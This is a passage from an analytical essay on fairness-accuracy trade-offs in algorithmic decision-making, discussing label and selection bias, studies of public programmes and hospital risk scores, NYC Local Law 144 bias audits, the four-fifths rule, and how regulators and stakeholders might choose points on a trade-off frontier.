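Favier and colleagues show that biased labels can't explain the whole difference between the shares of men and women marked suitable if the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's sex and true suitability. If some unsuitable men had been marked suitable, they should have included a few with bachelor's degrees. If some suitable men had been marked unsuitable, they should have included a few with doctorates. Neither happened, so 71% of men are truly suitable. Similar reasoning shows that at most 41% of women are.

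The data do fit another account, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable, but a third of the suitable women were wrongly labelled unsuitable. In that case 15 of the 37 women are suitable, and a system that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 0.31 in selection rates. Narrowing the gap from 0.44 to 0.31 could make the decisions more accurate, but narrowing it further would make them less accurate. A third possibility is that all the labels are correct. We can't tell from the table which of the last two accounts is true.

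Favier and colleagues also study selection bias, where the labels are right but the sample misrepresents the population. Suppose successful people from one group are less likely to appear in the data, while the other group is sampled fairly. Even if both groups are equally successful in the population, the correct model will usually show a gap when tested on that sample. A developer who forces that gap to zero will overcorrect.

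Wick and colleagues saw this in their simulations. When the training data had selection bias, two of their three fairness methods treated the other group unfairly. The third avoided this by using unlabelled records without selection bias, but a NeurIPS reviewer objected that it isn't obvious how to get such records in practice.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define the fair world causally, as one where the demographic attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through features such as debt. One of their methods approximates this world by moving people to the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, a Black applicant whose debt ratio is at the 30th percentile among Black applicants is given the 30th-percentile debt ratio among white applicants. The method also adjusts outcomes.

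In a simulated fair world, base rates are equal across groups. This is one of the exceptions to the impossibility results, so fairness metrics that usually conflict can all be satisfied. In 25 simulated credit datasets, stronger fairness penalties lowered performance on the original test data but raised it on data from the fair world.

Leininger and colleagues also used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Scores for four kinds of fairness, where 1 means no gap, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on the original data and were all above 0.97 on the adjusted data. The models' ability to rank approved applicants above refused ones hardly changed (0.716 before and about 0.71 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

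The mortgage results are weaker evidence than the simulations, because the models trained on adjusted data were also tested on adjusted outcomes. Nobody can check whether the adjusted outcomes match the decisions lenders would have made in a fair world. The outcome is also approval, not repayment, so the data can't be used to estimate what the adjusted decisions would cost a bank.

Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a correct diagram of causes and effects, and that in this study it treats every effect of race as unjust. Someone who thinks a bank may consider an applicant's actual debt, whatever its origin, would adjust less and get a different trade-off.

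### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) used recorded outcomes rather than constructing a fair world. They found almost no trade-off, although the usual argument predicts one when recorded outcomes are used.

In each setting, a programme could help only a fixed number of people, schools or buildings, so the model was used to select those at highest risk. The last column gives the p-value for the change in precision (the share of selected cases that turned out positive).

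| Setting | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | race | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | violation within a year | 43% | 500 | neighbourhood income | 0.47 |
| Support for students in El Salvador | not returning to school | 25% | 10,000 | age relative to grade | 0.71 |
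| Help with school fundraising in the United States | project not fully funded | 24% | 1,000 | school poverty | 0.83 |

The first three come from work with government agencies. The fundraising programme is hypothetical, but it uses public data that other researchers can check.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured disparity as the ratio of the groups' true positive rates. Before correction, the models favoured one group substantially in all four settings. In Kansas, the rate was about 50% higher for white people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. They then used earlier data to choose a separate threshold for each group that would equalise the rates while keeping the number of places fixed, and tested these thresholds on later data. Disparities fell substantially, and precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in every setting.

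The small differences are fairly convincing evidence that little precision was lost, although high p-values don't prove that there was no loss. The loss could be this small if the people swapped have similar risks. Suppose the lowest-ranked people selected from one group have a 50% risk, and the next in line from the other group have a 48% risk. If the programme replaces 50 of the first with 50 of the second, it loses one correct selection on average, which lowers precision on a list of 500 by 0.2 percentage points.

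Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that correcting disparities would reduce accuracy more if programmes had many more places, or if the features predicted outcomes much less well for one group, as in Dutta and colleagues' theory. In the Kansas data, though, precision stayed almost the same after correction at every list length they tried. They didn't test whether correcting for one attribute makes disparities in another worse, which Chen and colleagues often found.

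Some people can lose out even when the loss of accuracy is negligible. With 500 places, each extra place for a Black resident is one fewer for somebody else. The recorded outcomes can also be biased, because a jail booking depends on whom the police arrest as well as on what people do.

### Is the trade-off "inherent"?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the common claim that the trade-off is inherent or unavoidable. They compare the trade-off to that of a factory dividing a fixed supply of steel between cars and planes, where more of one means fewer of the other. In their view, researchers who put fairness and accuracy on this kind of trade-off curve have already assumed that the two compete.

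Cooper and Abrams also deny that accuracy is a neutral measure. It usually means agreement with the labels, which can record past discrimination. American lenders who practised redlining refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely to default. A model trained on those records would repeat the mistake and be rated accurate for doing so. Cooper and Abrams add that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the "cost of accuracy", which leaves the burden of justification on those who argue for fairness. They also question collecting more data on marginalised people as a remedy.

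Their criticism of the word "inherent" seems right to me, since the hiring example, the student data and the public programmes all count against an inherent trade-off. But the claim that a trade-off curve assumes a conflict goes too far, because a plot of several settings doesn't have to slope downwards. If the employer in the hiring example plotted true accuracy, the corrected system would dominate the other four, and the frontier would be a single point. Rodolfa and colleagues found out how little accuracy they lost by measuring accuracy and disparity before and after the correction. If they had reported only the final disparity, readers could still have assumed the usual trade-off.

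Evaluators should therefore report the dominated settings too. If accuracy rises throughout as the gap narrows, the frontier is a single point, and readers who see only the frontier can't tell that accuracy and fairness improved together.

Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that the trade-off reflects a real limit, which they estimate with their label-space curve. In their view, the limit comes from the data, not from any particular algorithm, and it arises when the outcome and the demographic attribute are statistically dependent.

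For demographic parity, the labels in the dataset limit how accurate a system can be. Measured against the recruiters' labels, no system without a gap in selection rates can have an accuracy above 0.90. But the corrected system has no gap and, measured against reality, makes no mistakes. The limit is firmer when the labels are right, as in the loan example, where even perfect prediction leaves a gap. Perfect prediction satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, so for these two measures the limit depends on how much information the system has.

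### Reading a frontier without the true labels

Most evaluators will never have a second, better set of labels. They can still calculate how much label bias it would take to reverse the slope. Suppose the employer compares the copy of the recruiters with a system that selects 20 more women, all of whom the recruiters had marked as unqualified. If m of those 20 women are in fact qualified, and the recruiters were right about everyone else, the true accuracies are

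- copy of the recruiters: (200 − m)/200
- system that selects 20 more women: (180 + m)/200

The fairer system is more accurate if m is above 10, meaning more than half of the extra women are qualified. The employer could investigate this by giving some of them a work trial. That would be much cheaper than relabelling the whole dataset, though a trial of only a few women would leave a wide margin of error.

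Without such a check, a frontier describes only one dataset, one set of measures and the decision rules that the evaluator allowed. A bank with reliable repayment records can still use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing the gap with its present data. To show that nobody could lend both fairly and accurately, an evaluator would have to establish that the labels are right, that the sample represents the applicants, and that no obtainable information could improve the predictions enough to remove the conflict. None of the studies here establishes all of that for a real decision.

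## When is a single number still needed, and who chooses the point on the frontier?

Even a bank with reliable repayment records and a well-estimated frontier has to pick one setting before it can lend to anyone. An applicant it refuses will mainly want to know how the bank treats her group at that setting, rather than at others it could have chosen.

People who make or enforce rules need a single figure too. An employer needs to know in advance what counts as a violation, and a regulator who oversees thousands of employers can't negotiate a point on a frontier with each of them. A limit fixed in advance also stops an operator from seeing its results first and then choosing a standard they meet. The limits in Meta's settlement made the company change how it delivered housing ads, even though they left room for levelling down. A single figure is also easier to check, because anyone can tell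 whether 0.72 is below 0.80 but few people can read a frontier with three axes.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted guidelines for judging whether a hiring or promotion procedure has a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intends this. They use the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

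Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. Here are the figures for an invented screening tool:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 500 | 235 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| All women | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| All white applicants | 500 | 235 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
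| White men | 250 | 125 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 110 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Black men | 250 | 110 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Black women | 250 | 90 | 0.36 | **0.72** |

The tool passes when sex and race are checked separately, but the ratio for Black women is only 0.72. The employer could raise it to 0.80 by cutting the selection rate for white men from 0.50 to 0.45, without selecting any more Black women.

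The 0.80 limit is a rule of thumb. The guidelines let agencies act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.80.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions, uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists the conditions for using such a tool on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*: a bias audit within the past year, public information about the audit, and notices to candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

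An independent auditor must calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The published summary must give these ratios, the rates used to calculate them, the number of applicants, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Auditors may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include its size and rate. The employer in the example would therefore have to publish the ratio of 0.72 for Black women. Local Law 144 would not require it to act on the figure, although other discrimination laws might.

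Many tools give candidates a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the employer interviews the top 20:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| In the top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The published ratio would be 0.92, although candidates from group B are less than half as likely to get an interview. The law standardises the figure by requiring every scoring tool to be measured at the same operating point, which may not be the one the employer uses.

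Few employers have published audits. By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found only five companies that had done so (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search described in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't easily check this.

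Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.80. Most tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but employers with worse results also had more reason to stop using their tool or to decide that the law didn't cover it, so readers can't use the published ratios to estimate how hiring tools perform in general.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Fines can be up to $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter companies if the regulator rarely finds violations.

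The law was still in force in 2026, and the city had started to put more effort into enforcing it. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November, WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money and staff and a new research division. It also advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These steps increase the city's ability to enforce the law, but they aren't evidence that more employers comply.

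New York's experience is a poor test of whether single numbers work, because the city required a table of rates and ratios, set no limit on the values in it, and let employers judge whether they had to publish it.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

An impact ratio can start a discrimination case but usually can't decide it. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe the typical American procedure as three steps:

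1. A court or agency determines whether a practice harms one protected group more than another.
2. If it does, the organisation can defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate interest, such as hiring competent staff.
3. If that defence succeeds, the practice is still unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the same interest.

To complete the last step, the court needs to know what other systems could achieve, which is the information a frontier contains. It can ignore any system on the frontier that serves the organisation's interest less well than the one in use.

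In the bank example, setting L is a less discriminatory alternative to setting M because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Compared with K, L halves the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 but lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, so a court would have to decide whether L still serves the same interest and therefore counts as an alternative to K.

### Testing for an improvement

Auerbach and colleagues turn the last step into a statistical test. Let A₁ and A₂ be an algorithm's accuracy for two groups, where "accuracy" can stand for profit or any other goal of the organisation. A new algorithm improves on the current one if

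- new A₁ > (1 + d₁) × current A₁
- new A₂ > (1 + d₂) × current A₂
- new gap < (1 − d₃) × current gap

If all three values of d are zero, any improvement counts. A regulator who thinks only a large reduction matters could set d₃ to 0.5, which requires the new algorithm to at least halve the gap. American courts disagree about whether to ask if a disparity is large enough to matter in practice. By a 2017 count that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six federal appeals circuits endorsed asking this, three opposed it, and three had no clear precedent.

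The test starts from the assumption that no such improvement exists. The analyst then goes through these steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a promising new algorithm, by any method.
3. Use the other part to test the three inequalities. The new algorithm has to pass all three tests, so the result is only as strong as the weakest of them.
4. Repeat this with new splits and take the median p-value. To claim an improvement at the 5% level, the median must be below 2.5%.

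Repeating the split and using the median p-value guards against selective reporting, because a low median is much harder to get by luck than a single low p-value. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, if the p-values are independent, seven splits are enough to make the procedure harder to manipulate than a single-split test.

A levelled-down algorithm can't pass when d₁ and d₂ are zero, because accuracy has to rise for both groups. The analyst can also limit the search to algorithms that the organisation could lawfully use. In hiring, US law has banned employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, so a frontier drawn with group thresholds may consist largely of settings that an employer can't adopt.

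### The hospital algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to enrol patients in a programme of intensive care management. Their data cover 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on predicted health costs, and the hospital automatically enrolled those in the top 3%.

They measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year. A higher number means the programme reached people with greater needs. The gap is the difference between Black and white enrolled patients. As an alternative, they trained a random forest to predict illnesses instead of costs, with the same number of places and without using race. The figures here are averages over their seven splits.

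| | Current algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The Black patients selected by the current algorithm were sicker than the white patients it selected, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The alternative selected sicker patients in both groups and reduced the gap by about 80%. The median p-value was 0.0001. After allowing for chance, Auerbach and colleagues could support a reduction of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy.

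If the hospital claimed that it aimed to find the patients with the greatest needs, the finding that its algorithm could be improved would be strong evidence against it. But when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by expected health costs, they could not establish an improvement, which isn't surprising because the current algorithm was built to predict costs. A hospital would therefore have a much better defence if it persuaded an agency to accept cost prediction as a legitimate interest.

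The test is also better at showing that an algorithm can be improved than at showing that it can't. Even a crude search is enough if it finds an improvement. When the test finds none, there may be none to find, there may be too little data, or the analyst may not have searched well enough. Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which gives a company some reason not to search hard.

### Changes in US policy

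The legal pressure to search has weakened at the federal level. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* on a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

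An order or a memo can't repeal that law, and workers can still sue their employers under it. Patients have less protection. Auerbach and colleagues explain that in federally funded programmes, the agency that provides the money is responsible for enforcement. If the agency loses interest, a case like the hospital's may never begin, even if the statistical evidence is strong.

Some states have taken a different approach, though not one based on frontiers. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audit. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, so employers will still have some reason to test their tools.

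### Seeing the trade-offs before setting the limit

Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that fixing a fairness constraint before looking at the attainable trade-offs can mislead. In their lending example, one fairness goal required almost no sacrifice, while another required a large one. A regulator who set a rule without knowing this might accidentally demand a large sacrifice, or settle for a lax limit when a strict one would have required almost none. Gupta and colleagues want the people with a stake in the decision to see the options and then choose jointly.

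Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (2025), add that people may not know their preferences until they have seen how a system performs under different trade-offs. This is plausible, but it is a claim about people, and the paper's results on two datasets and three types of neural network can't confirm it.

The main objection is that the operator usually owns the data and the models, so it will see the frontier first and can argue for whatever limit suits it. *First-See-Then-Design* assumes that the other parties will have real influence over the choice, but publishing a frontier doesn't give them any. A bank, for example, could publish 20 settings, pick the most profitable, and describe the choice as transparent.

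The operator also influences the choice before anyone draws a curve. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, break the design of a fair decision rule into six value judgements:

- how to measure the benefit to the decision-maker
- how to measure the benefit to the people affected
- which groups to compare
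- which people have a moral claim to equal consideration
- whether justice means equality or some other pattern, such as doing the best for the worst-off group
- how far to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision-maker's benefit

Only the last of these is a choice of a point on the frontier. The other five determine the axes, much as the choice of the false positive share by officials in Amsterdam did. Hertweck and colleagues want both decision-makers and the people affected to state their values on all six, and they cite an argument that the choice of metric is political and should be made democratically. If the public only chose a point on a finished frontier, whoever drew it would still have made most of the judgements.

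### Three principles, three points

Balashankar and Lees, in *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs*, also favour publishing the trade-offs, so that credit applicants can contest the principle behind a choice. In their example from the German Credit data, the best accuracy that any model reached was 91% for older men and 73% for younger women. They compare two principles for choosing a model:

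| Principle | Older men | Younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice: each group gives up the same share of its best accuracy | 89% | 71.4% |
| Equal accuracy | 73% | 73% |

Equal accuracy is better for younger women by 1.6 points and worse for older men by 16. A third principle, maximin, would keep younger women at 73% and then maximise accuracy for older men. The example doesn't include that figure, but any model with 73% accuracy for younger women and more than 73% for older men would dominate the equal-accuracy model.

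Balashankar and Lees accept that either of their two principles may be right in some contexts, but they object to hiding the choice behind a goal such as minimising the overall error. Their figures are less solid than their argument because the test set has only 200 people in eight groups, so one person accounts for about 4 points of accuracy in an average group. The 1.6-point difference between the two options for younger women could easily be due to chance.

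### A limit or a price?

Everything so far treats fairness as something an operator may give up for a large enough gain. On a rights-based view, some disparities are wrongs, and the profit they bring is no reason to allow them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against collective goals.

A bank that puts a price on fairness and a bank that sets a limit on the gap can respond differently when profits change. Suppose setting K earns the first bank $1 million a year more than setting L, and the bank values L's smaller gap at $1.5 million. It chooses L. If K's advantage grows to $2 million, it switches to K. A bank that treats a gap of 0.10 as a limit stays with L whatever K earns.

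American law lets an employer trade fairness against business needs when a disparity is unintended. The employer can defend the practice that causes the disparity as a business necessity, provided that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. But it can't defend deliberately rejecting Black applicants by showing that doing so was profitable.

It is hard to derive a limit from the rights-based view. If people have a right to equal treatment, a gap of 0.10 seems to violate it just as a gap of 0.20 does. Yet reducing every gap to zero is usually impossible when base rates differ, and sampling error alone would make a perfectly fair system miss that target. Because rights belong to individuals and a gap describes groups, a bank could also meet the limit and still violate a particular applicant's rights.

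The case for a firm limit on disparity is most persuasive when meeting the limit only costs money. In medicine, a stricter limit may lead to missed diagnoses, and the patients harmed have rights too. Even someone who accepts a firm limit can therefore use the frontier to find out who is harmed by it and whether a better model could reduce that harm.

### What do people choose?

Asking people may not settle which point on the frontier to choose. In *An empirical study on the perceived fairness of realistic, imperfect machine learning models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues had 502 online workers compare two models for deciding whether to grant bail. In each pair, one model equalised one property across racial groups and let another differ, and the other did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes, and whether the model considered race.

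Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and each side of every trade-off had a non-trivial share of participants who strongly preferred it. A group that had to choose a model together would probably still need a vote, or someone with the authority to decide.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about frontiers. Participants chose between two models, which is easier than choosing from a curve with many points, and they had nothing at stake. The experiment also doesn't show whether people's preferences change once they see what they would have to give up to meet a limit. The argument for looking at the frontier before setting a limit depends on that change.

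### Combining a limit with more information

Several reporting formats keep a definite figure but publish more information with it. The simplest is a table by group, like the one in Local Law 144. It shows every group's rate at one setting, and readers can calculate the gap or ratio they prefer. If the table includes error rates as well as selection rates, readers can also detect levelling down by comparing it with the previous year's table, but they can't tell whether a fairer system was available.

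Reporting the result for the worst-off group gives a single number that an operator can raise only by helping that group. This number suits rules that set a minimum rate for every group, but it doesn't reflect results for the other groups. In the credit example, a model with 73% accuracy for both groups would score the same as one with 73% for younger women and 85% for older men. The smallest groups also have the noisiest results, so the worst result is often partly due to chance.

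Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, set both a maximum disparity and a minimum utility. They average the gap in selection rates over all possible cut-offs, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off such as New York's median. The minimum utility stops an operator from meeting the fairness limit with a useless model. But they presume that a system complies unless the data show otherwise, just as Auerbach and colleagues presume that no better algorithm exists. With either test, an operator with little data will probably get to keep its system, so a regulator would also need to require enough data from each group.

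A fixed limit with a published frontier offers the most information. The operator must meet the limit, and the public can see from the frontier how much performance a stricter one would sacrifice. This arrangement is also the most expensive, and it lets the operator exaggerate that loss by leaving its best models off the frontier. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting outside researchers search for better models on the same data, which is essentially what Auerbach and colleagues did with the hospital's algorithm.

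Timing can also address part of the objection to looking at the frontier before choosing a point on it. A regulator could require frontiers from several lenders based on last year's applications, hold a public consultation, and then set one limit for next year's. The regulator would know roughly what trade-off the limit involves before choosing it, and no lender could adjust the limit after seeing its own results.
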